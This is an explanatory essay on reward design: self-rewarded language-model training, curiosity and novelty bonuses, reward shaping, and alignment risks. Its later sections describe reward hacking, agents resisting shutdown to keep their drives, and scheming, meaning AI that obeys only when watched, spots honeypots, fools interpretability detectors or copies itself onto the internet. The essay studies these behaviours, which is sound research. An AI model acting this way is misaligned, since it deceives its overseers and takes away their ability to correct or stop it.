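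The gains were much smaller outside mathematics. Across the six models in the main comparison, scores on three mathematics tests rose by 5.4 to 40.3 points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. One possible reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong answers fall on a few options instead of scattering over hundreds of numbers. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for most essays. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reports that another group has extended the approach to reasoning about images.

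### When one answer fits every question

A model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that this eventually happens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three sets of problems. On two, it did about as well as with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its test scores peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while scores from training with the answer key kept rising gradually.

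After the collapse, the model wrote a string of nearly random tokens followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every question. Its reward rose sharply at the same time, so the training had worked as designed. The reward measures only whether the model's answers agree with each other, and producing matching answers is easier than solving hard problems.

The same team saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 AIME questions alone. The model soon settled on one answer to each question, so all its attempts earned the same reward and it had nothing more to learn from. A large set keeps supplying new questions, which favours a habit that earns reward on all of them.

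Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when the model's score fell on a small set of problems with known answers; 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset was enough. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which worked even when the researchers judged easiness by how strongly the model's answers agreed. The third was to take all the votes before training and keep them fixed.

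Holding the votes fixed made training more stable, whereas holding the confidence scorer fixed had led the model to game it. The difference makes sense because a fixed vote gives each question one target answer, which the model cannot change by writing more. A fixed scorer rates whatever the model writes, so the model can search for text that scores well.

Work from 2026 has mostly focused on which votes to trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* warns that voting can amplify errors when agreement is weak, so its method accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and uses votes to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that the most common answer to a complex problem is often wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with outside tools, which can correct a wrong majority answer. According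 to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the field still lacks a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable.

### What the early gains consist of

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on three confidence rewards, including self-certainty. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates, then fell, eventually below where they had started. Much of the early improvement seems to come from putting answers in the required format. The next table shows Qwen2.5-3B's results on a test of 500 problems, where a right answer counts only if it is in that format.

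| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its categories add up to 261. The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 updates, although the model found two fewer right answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to a loss of entropy. They prove that all three rewards make a simplified model's choices less varied. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became less common during training. At first this helped, because the models stopped rambling and finished their answers. Later they settled too quickly on wrong answers. Models with extensive mathematical training did not show this decline.

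The two teams disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same problems for roughly 117 updates, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Different settings may explain the disagreement, since Zhao, Kang and colleagues had found larger models very sensitive to them. Zhang and colleagues also report little benefit for models that had already learned to follow instructions, though one such model, the Llama model in the earlier table, gained four points.

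Other results suggest that the models already had much of the ability before training. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 0.2 per cent of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems before training with Intuitor and 71.1 per cent afterwards. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from rewards for its own confidence, and its original answers were often repetitive nonsense. Zuo and colleagues found that a similar model solved only 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems in one test but 36.3 per cent of those of medium difficulty, which suggests that mathematics was not its main difficulty. After training, it solved 71.2 per cent of the easiest problems, with answers about a quarter as long. It gained 16.8 points on the hardest problems, where it had less knowledge to draw on, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

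### Rewards with no information

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues discovered in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random or incorrect rewards could substantially raise the scores of models such as Qwen2.5-Math. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test with three kinds of reward: one decided by a coin toss, one given only for wrong answers, and one given for matching a wrong majority answer.

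Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the model already knows or from a side effect of training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the improvement to data contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the effect to particular layers of the network and argues that training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises a side effect of the learning rule, which limits the size of each change in probability. With random rewards, the updates mainly alter how varied the model's answers are. The paper considers contamination unlikely in its own experiments because the problems it used for training do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data.

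Random rewards do not help every model. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues used them to train Qwen2.5-3B, its performance deteriorated severely. But the gains from random rewards weaken evidence that comes only from Qwen2.5-Math, including all the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. The OLMo-2 result is more convincing because that model's training data are public. Zuo and colleagues also reported gains from self-generated rewards with Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, though not on every test.

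A reward calculated from a model's own answers adds no new facts. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward based on voting among those answers contains no more information about whether an answer is right than the answer itself does. Training on such a reward could still produce new abilities, because practice can turn a method the model rarely uses into one it uses reliably and then builds on. So far, the evidence mainly shows that models got better at using abilities they already had. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own games, but its reward came from the rules of Go, which always identify the winner correctly.

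### Tasks the model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the same language model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter provides a similar outside check on the results by running the code.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes a program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky operations and gives the same result twice. The system starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

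For solving a task, the model earns 1 if the interpreter confirms its answer. For inventing one, its reward depends on the average success rate, s, over several attempts:

r_propose = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A task's reward is the fraction of attempts in which the model fails to solve it, except that a task the model always or never solves gets zero. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets 0.875 and a task solved seven times gets 0.125. The highest rewards go to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, which resembles the way autotelic agents choose goals of intermediate difficulty. The model also loses points for answers in the wrong format.

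The formula measures how often the model succeeds now, not whether it is improving, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe the aim as maximising learning progress. It can therefore reward tasks that are as unlearnable for the model as predicting coin tosses. If a program prints "yes" or "no" after a calculation too scrambled for the model to follow, the model can still guess correctly about half the time, which gives the task a reward of about 0.5. The check for repeatable results excludes random programs but still allows repeatable ones whose output looks random to the model.

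A Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on average across six mathematics tests after training only on coding tasks, whereas models trained on coding problems written by people improved by only 0.65 points on average in mathematics. Larger models gained more across mathematics and coding combined, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model, however, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on problems that people had collected.

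Part of the improvement may again come from better use of existing knowledge. A general Qwen model of the same size, trained to follow instructions in the usual way, already averaged 37.0 per cent in mathematics. But the interpreter gives the model information that voting and confidence cannot, because a wrong prediction fails even when every attempt produces it. The researchers still chose the three types of task and the rule for difficulty, and the method depends on tasks that a computer can check.

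### Confidence narrows and curiosity widens

Confidence rewards are close to the opposite of curiosity. One of the rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

r = (1/|y|) log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and |y| is the answer's length. The model gets a higher reward for an answer it was already likely to write, so training concentrates its attempts on a few answers. Negating the formula would reward answers the model rarely writes and spread its attempts more widely.

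Training with an answer key also narrows a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to results from such training, R = −a e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. A bonus for variety might delay reaching that limit and leave the model more to learn from.

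The reversed formula would be a poor reward by itself, because nonsense is also improbable. Researchers therefore add curiosity to a checked reward:

r = r_checked + β r_curiosity

*CDE* (2025) applies curiosity-driven exploration, for which it is named, to language models, and cites earlier work on visit counts and random network distillation. Those methods had problems with camera images that also arise with text. Two answers almost never match word for word, so an exploration bonus could reward a model for rephrasing the same solution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that entropy can help stabilise training but cannot replace a reward for correct answers.

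To measure whether a bonus has widened a model's abilities, researchers can compare its average accuracy on one attempt, called pass@1, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves a hard one, while a second solves the easy problem 50 per cent of the time and the hard one 10 per cent. With one attempt at each problem, the first, narrower model has the higher average success rate, at 45 per cent against 30. If a model gets 32 attempts at each problem and needs to succeed only once, the first model still solves only the easy one and averages 50 per cent, while the second averages about 98.

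Guessing can also raise pass@k scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 63 per cent of the problems if it had a thousand attempts at each.

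## How an added drive can distort the task

Most designers who use a drive train the agent on the weighted sum that Yu and colleagues describe. With a single number, β, for the strength of the drive, it is

r = r_ext + β r_int

The designer still judges the agent by r_ext alone, so an agent that learns the policy with the highest total reward, as it was trained to do, may still do badly at the task.

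### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose the house robot is two steps away from a cup worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The reward comes on the second step, so fetching the cup has a return of 0.9. Next to the robot is a noisy television, and a bonus for prediction errors gives the robot 0.2 for every step it spends circling in front of the screen, without ever fading. Circling for ever has a return of

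0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2

The robot never fetches the cup, and even a much smaller bonus would have this effect. Waiting one step lowers the cup's return from 0.9 to 0.81, so any lasting bonus above 0.09 per step makes waiting worthwhile at every step.

Now suppose the bonus fades like a count bonus, as 0.2/√N, where N is the number of steps the robot has spent circling, including the current one. Another step of circling is worthwhile as long as the bonus exceeds the 0.09 of discounted reward lost by delaying the cup. The bonus is 0.1 on the fourth step and 0.089 on the fifth, so the robot circles for four steps and then fetches the cup. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the loss from each step's delay to 0.0099, and the robot circles for 408 steps. If the count resets with every episode, the robot repeats this circling in each one.

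A smaller β would shorten the delay but also weaken exploration, and the best setting varies from task to task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared agents trained on 61 Atari games with and without a novelty bonus from random network distillation. With the value of β that worked best across the games, the agent with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of outscoring the one without it. When the researchers tuned β separately on a smaller set of games, no setting helped consistently.

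### Extra reward that cancels out

Engineers had already encountered this problem with rewards they designed by hand. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and gave it extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward without ever reaching the goal.

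This failure led to a theorem about which extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing the best policy. The function Φ, called the potential, gives each situation a number, such as a rough measure of how close it is to the cup. The agent gains reward by moving to a higher potential and loses it by moving back.

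The proof adds up the extra reward along a path from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the path goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer must set the final potential to zero, or the agent could gain by choosing where to finish. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after s₀. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

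Suppose squares A, B and C in the corridor have potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and D, where the run ends, has 0. A robot that walks straight to the cup gets extra rewards of 0.27, 0.24 and −0.6. After discounting, these are 0.27, 0.216 and −0.486, which add up to zero. If the robot instead steps back from B to A on its second move, it loses 0.3, or 0.27 after discounting, which cancels what it gained by entering B, so it gets no net extra reward from circling.

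Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such shaping gives a Q-learning agent the same head start as setting its initial estimates to the potentials. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each situation as the potential, where the designer knows it. But a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the robot. With this potential, every correct step in the corridor would earn a total of 0 and every wrong step a negative amount, so a robot that looked one step ahead would always choose correctly.

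Curiosity and novelty bonuses do not cancel like this, because the total bonus depends on the agent's route. A count bonus rewards the robot for entering an unfamiliar room and takes nothing away when it leaves, so a tour of several rooms earns a positive total. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that does not come from a potential can make the best policy worse in some environment. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, while these bonuses change during training, but that alone would not be a problem, since Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

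### Subtracting the bonus later

A designer can cancel the bonus by subtracting it later. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give the agent its usual bonus until the last step of an episode. They then subtract every bonus, first dividing each one by the discount factor γ once for every step since the agent received it. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 received three steps before the end becomes a penalty of 0.2/0.9³, or about 0.27. This offsets the discounting, so the agent cannot reduce the loss by delaying the end of the episode.

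The delay is meant to let the agent explore at first, while its value estimates reflect only the bonus. As the effect of the final subtraction spreads backwards through those estimates, the agent learns that novelty adds nothing to its return.

In a more general version, the program subtracts each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of one step, the robot at the television gets 0.2 on its first step and 0.2 − 0.2/0.9, or about −0.022, on every later one. The discounted total is zero, so the cup is worth more.

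The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does afterwards. Curiosity and novelty bonuses usually meet this condition, but most rewards based on empowerment do not.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. They set the discount factor γ to 0.995 and added a bonus of 0.025/n for the nth visit to a position in an episode. An agent about to reach the goal loses 0.005 by waiting a step, but the bonus for each of its first four visits to a position is larger than that. The agent can therefore gain by delaying the goal to collect bonuses, a danger the researchers call "procrastinating".

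Novelty bonuses are almost always positive, so subtracting them at the end can make the later parts of an episode look bad. Some of the tested versions therefore reduce every bonus by the average bonus so far. The table shows how much training each version needed and how many steps it then took to reach the goal.

| Bonus | Training steps needed | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | – |
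| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Subtracted at the end | Did not learn | – |
| Subtracted at the end, average removed | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Subtracted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Subtracted after 10 steps, average removed | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Subtracted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Subtracted after 1 step, average removed | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus learned the task but delayed reaching the goal. Subtracting the bonus after ten steps removed most of the delay and cut training by about four-fifths. With a bonus of 0.005/n and a γ of 0.99, waiting just before the goal reduced the agent's return by 0.01 and added at most 0.005 in bonus. The agent with the ordinary bonus then took 37.3 steps, close to the 35.9 of an agent with no bonus.

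The guarantee is about which policy is best, not whether an agent will find it, as the failures in the table show. The benefit was also smaller in a second task, where the agent had to walk along a cliff without falling off. On a short cliff, the agent without a bonus found the best route after about 500 attempts, while the agent using random network distillation took about 4,000. Removing the average and subtracting the bonus later largely prevented this delay. On a longer cliff, where the researchers expected a bonus to be necessary, the agent without one was still among the best.

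### Safe bonuses in a hard game

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder test because a novelty bonus helps agents greatly in that game. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team found that their earlier methods did worse there than ordinary random network distillation.

When the program subtracted the bonus at the end of the game, the agent never scored. The amount subtracted grows with every step, and a game can last a very long time. With γ at 0.99, a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier grows about 23,000-fold, so the final penalty outweighs everything else the agent could learn from. Subtracting the bonus after one step worked better but still did significantly worse than the ordinary bonus.

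They also tried fading the bonus, a method Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022. The bonus shrinks steadily to zero, and the agent then trains on the task reward alone. In the television example, the bonus stops distorting the robot's choice once it falls below 45 per cent of its original strength. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent did well at first, but its scores dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. Its good start may simply mean that the usual bonus was too strong.

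Chen and colleagues found that a fading bonus did better than a constant one across their Atari games, though the two had nearly the same average score in the games where novelty helped most. The bonus stopped fading at a preset minimum, which may be one reason the agent did not lose its skills.

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions are best for the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. Suppose fetching the cup now has a task value of 0.9, while circling once and then fetching it has a task value of 0.81 plus a bonus of 0.2. The method cuts the bonus to just under 0.09, so circling remains slightly worse. If a bonus would make one of several equally good actions look worse than the others, the method raises the reward for that action instead. An agent can therefore keep receiving bonuses indefinitely,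 and its total bonus can depend on what it does.

The proof assumes accurate values and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when a small change would be better. A real agent has only estimates, which are poor early in training. If it wrongly predicts that there is nothing behind a door, the correction may remove the bonus that would have led it to look. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases the correction in during training. It scored significantly higher than ordinary random network distillation, with 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest because they tried three versions on a single game, but all three did significantly better than the fading bonus.

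### Requiring the agent to do the task first

Chen and colleagues put the designer's priority into the training objective. The agent maximises the total of both rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as possible:

maximise J_ext+int(π) subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

J is the expected return, as before. The difficulty is that nobody knows the maximum on the right. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, estimates it by training a second policy on task reward alone. The first policy, which also receives the bonus, learns from

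(1 + α) r_ext + r_int

The program raises α, which makes task reward count for more, when the first policy does worse at the task than the second, and lowers it when the first policy does better. In the television example, the robot stops circling once α exceeds about 1.22, because delaying by a step then loses more reward than the 0.2 bonus adds. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's experience.

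The researchers built a small map with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. The dots distracted an agent that had an ordinary novelty bonus, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. An agent trained with EIPO did better than both. During roughly its first 500,000 steps, α fell and the agent explored more. After the agent found the reward, α levelled off and then rose.

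On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of outscoring the agent without a bonus and a 59 per cent chance of outscoring the fading bonus. In the games where novelty helped, it did about as well as the best version of random network distillation. In most games α rose during training, as it would under a fading schedule, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end, just as the score jumped, which a fixed schedule would not have allowed.

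EIPO does not guarantee the best policy in practice. Its second policy is only the best one found so far, so if neither policy has found the cup, comparing them does not discourage the robot from staying at the television. The gains were also less consistent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module than with random network distillation.

### One policy to explore and another to act

A designer can also train one policy to explore with the bonus and a second to do the task, learning from the same experience but using only task reward. The designer then deploys the second policy. Never Give Up similarly trains 32 policies, one of them with the novelty bonus set to zero.

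This prevents the drive from changing what the acting policy is trained to do, but the drive still determines which data it learns from. If the exploring robot spends all its time at the television, the acting policy gets thousands of examples of circling and perhaps none of fetching a cup. The acting policy may also make mistakes that the explorer never made, and it will have no examples of how to recover from them.

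Chen and colleagues tested a version in which a penalty keeps the exploring policy close to the acting one. Measured against an agent without a bonus, it did no better across all the games than ordinary random network distillation with a similar adjustment to the scale of the task reward. In the games where novelty helped, its average score was about 1.5, compared with 436 for EIPO and 427 for random network distillation. The penalty may have limited exploration, so the result does not count against separate policies in general, and Never Give Up did well on several hard games.

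### Faster learning towards the same goal

According to Bahrpeyma, researchers understand fairly well when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but know much less about when it makes that policy easier to learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ordinary novelty bonus beat several methods that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy, even though it has no such guarantee. A designer with limited training time may reasonably prefer a bonus that distorts the task in theory but leads to a higher score.

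The guarantee also limits how much a drive can change the agent's aims. Suppose the robot knows where the cup is, and opening an unfamiliar door on the way would delay it by one step and earn a bonus of 0.2. With an ordinary bonus, it opens the door, because the delay reduces its return by only 0.09. If the bonus cancels out, a fully trained robot goes straight to the cup. It may have opened many doors during training, but only as a way of learning the task.

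Chen and colleagues' constraint leaves the drive slightly more room. If two routes to the cup are equally short and one passes through the unfamiliar door, the drive can determine which one the robot takes, because both satisfy the constraint. It cannot make the robot take a longer route, even if something behind the door would have interested the designer. A designer who wants the robot to look anyway has to accept that the cup will arrive later or include looking behind doors in the task reward.

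## Whether drives make goals easier or harder to specify

Goal specification means stating what an agent should pursue, in a reward function or otherwise, so that it pursues what the designer meant. A drive to explore can reduce how much the designer has to state, but it can also leave the agent pursuing something that nobody chose for the outcomes it leads to. This problem matters more as agents become more capable.

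### Fewer rewards to get wrong

Designers often reward steps along the way to help an agent find a distant reward. Each extra reward is a guess about what progress looks like, and an agent can sometimes earn it without making progress. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles hitting them, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

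A simulated robot arm learned a similar shortcut in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). It had to stack a red brick on a blue one, and one of its intermediate rewards depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm earned that reward by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it.

A designer with a good exploration drive can drop rewards for intermediate steps. Without one, a designer who wants a house robot to fetch a cup from a distant kitchen might also reward it for opening the door, entering the kitchen, approaching the table and gripping the cup, and could specify any of these four rewards wrongly. If a novelty bonus gets the robot into new rooms, a single reward for delivering the cup may be enough, just as a single reward for reaching the vest was enough for the curious agents in *Doom*.

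A reward for one final outcome can also go wrong. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, which Steven Byrnes published in July 2026, describes how a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Only winning counted. The resulting player won by default because it requested moves extremely far away, which crashed the opposing program.

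Better exploration makes loopholes in a reward function easier to find. Undetected errors tend to be in situations the designer never considered, and a novelty drive rewards the agent for reaching unusual situations. A designer who replaces five rewards with one removes four possible sources of error, but the agent is more likely to find any error that remains.

### A second thing to want

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward actions or the state of the world. Curiosity is not behaviorist, because two robots can open the same door and receive different rewards if only one of them had predicted what was behind it. Byrnes gives curiosity as one of the few non-behaviorist rewards in textbook reinforcement learning, yet says that it makes the alignment problem harder, which is the problem of giving a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) the motivations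 its designers had in mind. He discusses this problem in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his online series on such systems.

Designers usually add a curiosity reward to help the agent learn, but the reward also changes what the agent tries to do. Suppose the house robot finds that its owner becomes very hard to predict when the keys are missing. A reward for prediction errors then encourages the robot to hide the keys. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could provoke unpredictable reactions in many other ways, and each would need its own penalty. The designer no longer has to list the steps towards the cup, but now has to list the things the robot must not do out of curiosity.

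Policy-preserving bonuses avoid this in theory. A designer could also plan to switch off an ordinary bonus once the robot has learned its way around. That is easy with today's small agents, but a more capable one might resist. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of a man in the middle of a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war. He would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because taking it would end the campaign. An agent that had come to care about making discoveries would have the same reason to protect its curiosity. Byrnes considers such resistance a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

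The order in which rewards arrive could make goals even harder to specify. Byrnes points out in his July 2026 FAQ that, in most forms of model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward function that has never produced a reward has no influence on what the agent currently wants. An agent that understood its own code might delete that part before it took effect. When a drive is combined with a sparse task reward, the robot earns novelty rewards from its first step but may earn nothing for cups until much later, so its early wants all come from the drive. The danger requires an agent that can rewrite its reward function, which the robots and game-players in these experiments could not do.

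### Control as an end in itself

A drive for control raises a particular worry because control is useful for almost any goal. Many alignment researchers hold that a capable agent will tend to seek power whatever its final goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that an agent can pursue nearly any goal more effectively if it makes copies of itself, gathers resources and stops people from shutting it down.

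Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to one room it can never leave, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to three such rooms. If the designer rewards the robot for reaching one particular room, and each of the four is equally likely to be that room, turning right is the best choice in three of the four cases. Alex Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In environments with certain symmetries, it is best under most reward functions to keep more options open, and to avoid being switched off where that would close them.

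The theorems concern the best policies, which a trained agent may never find. They are also based on a count of all possible reward functions, but designers do not choose theirs at random, so a designer who wanted the robot to go to the left-hand room would get one that turned left.

When rewarded for empowerment, the robot turns right every time, because the hall offers three outcomes, or about 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the room on the left offers none. It then stays in the hall, since going through any door would reduce its options. A robot that uses control only to fetch a cup leaves the hall for the room with the cup and needs no more control after delivering the cup, whereas a robot rewarded for control itself keeps seeking control.

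A drive for empowerment also makes shutdown bad in itself for the robot, because shutdown reduces its empowerment to zero, as death does. The robot therefore has a reason to resist being switched off even when it has no task to do, whereas a robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup has no such reason after delivering it.

However, empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can produce, not its influence over people or nations. For a robot that looks only a few steps ahead, a notebook to scribble in may provide enough of these outcomes. The drive becomes more dangerous as the agent looks further ahead and can affect more of the world. Leaving the drive out doesn't remove the danger, since the thesis about power also applies to agents with only an ordinary task reward.

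### Obeying a rule or not getting caught

Direct conditioning has a problem that no drive for exploration would solve. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, describes it in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). By scheming he means pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm, such as escaping human control. His argument is mainly about brain-like AGI, which does not yet exist but would learn a world model and use it to plan.

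A behaviorist reward function cannot distinguish between an agent that obeys a rule and an agent that breaks it without leaving any visible sign. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the agent, a detected one is worth −5 and obedience is worth 0. Its overseers detect nine violations in ten. If the agent cannot tell when they will notice, breaking the rule earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4

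and the agent learns to obey. But if it can recognise the tenth case, it learns that breaking the rule is worth 1 in that case and −5 in the others. Its best policy is then to obey nine times and cheat the tenth. Raising the penalty to 500 makes no difference, because this agent never pays it.

Byrnes argues that training sometimes rewards breaking the rule, but always rewards the policy of following it unless one can get away with breaking it. He expects a capable agent to learn to want to follow that policy, and to extend it from trivial violations to serious ones. His main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it had the chance. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost anything the original had learned to want.

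One reply is that a learning algorithm should settle on obedience because it is the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms already handle exceptions when these predict reward. A game-playing program can learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost has turned blue, and "break the rule only when nobody will notice" is the same kind of exception.

Overseers could also set honeypots, which are traps that look like chances to misbehave unobserved, and punish the agent whenever it takes one. Byrnes thinks this would teach the agent to recognise traps without removing its desire to misbehave. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and will do so if a riot leaves the front door open and the guards dead. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a test of whether something has gone wrong, but not as the main way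 to give an AI good motives.

In his view, replacing human judges with a learned reward model does not avoid the problem either. The model learns from examples that people supply, so an agent that can fool those people can probably fool the model too. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would reduce this risk but also discourage new ideas.

### How good the overseers must be

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to several steps of this argument in the comments. He argued that training rewards what an agent does within a limited period, so it should encourage a bid for power only if the bid pays off before the period ends. These periods are currently short. Byrnes replied that an agent that plans can care about results far beyond anything in its training, citing his ten-year-old son, who has a career plan for the next 30 years.

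Byrnes had also worried that training meant to produce only short-term wants might produce long-term ones by accident. Shah agreed that it might, but said this would only support "this might happen", not "this is doomed". Byrnes accepted the point and moved the worry to a footnote.

They disagreed mainly about AI assistants that help people supervise. Byrnes had written that such assistants would not be perfect. Shah answered that they need only be good enough to stop the agent from systematically exploiting them, which is a much lower standard, though still high. He accused Byrnes of assuming that a hostile AI has perfect abilities while every helpful AI is full of flaws.

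In the numerical example, the dispute is about whether the agent can recognise the tenth case. As long as it cannot, cheating is worth −4.4 and the reward favours obedience, even though one violation in ten goes unpunished. Byrnes replied that his claim is about what the agent wants, not what it will manage to do. A small child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go into space. Stopping him from going is easy, but stopping him from wanting to go is very hard, because someone would have to keep him from ever enjoying a high place.

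The claim in that reply is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Good supervision might stop an agent from ever acting on such a wish. Whether a few unpunished violations are enough to create the wish depends on how agents generalise, and neither of them offers an experiment on that.

Byrnes had originally argued that the assistants would be scheming too, so nobody could start the process. Shah proposed that a person who is not scheming help supervise the first AI, which would then help supervise the next. Byrnes conceded that this answered what he had written and revised the passage, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

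### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts could in principle distinguish honesty from successful deception. The designer might use interpretability tools, which analyse a neural network's internal activity, to try to detect and penalise an intention to deceive.

Another commenter on the essay argued that any imperfect reward of this kind fails in the same way. The agent would learn to produce the inner signs of sincerity that the detector measures, just as it might learn to avoid outward detection. Training would still reward "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and getting away with it would now include fooling the detector. The commenter nevertheless thought that rewarding inner states would be an improvement.

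Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his argument works perfectly well against at least some non-behaviorist rewards, including curiosity. For example, a curiosity reward for the house robot depends on the robot's internal state, but only on its predictions, so the robot gets the same reward for a discovery made by breaking into a locked cabinet as for one made with permission. A reward based on an agent's internal state helps with goal specification only if it measures something relevant to the goal.

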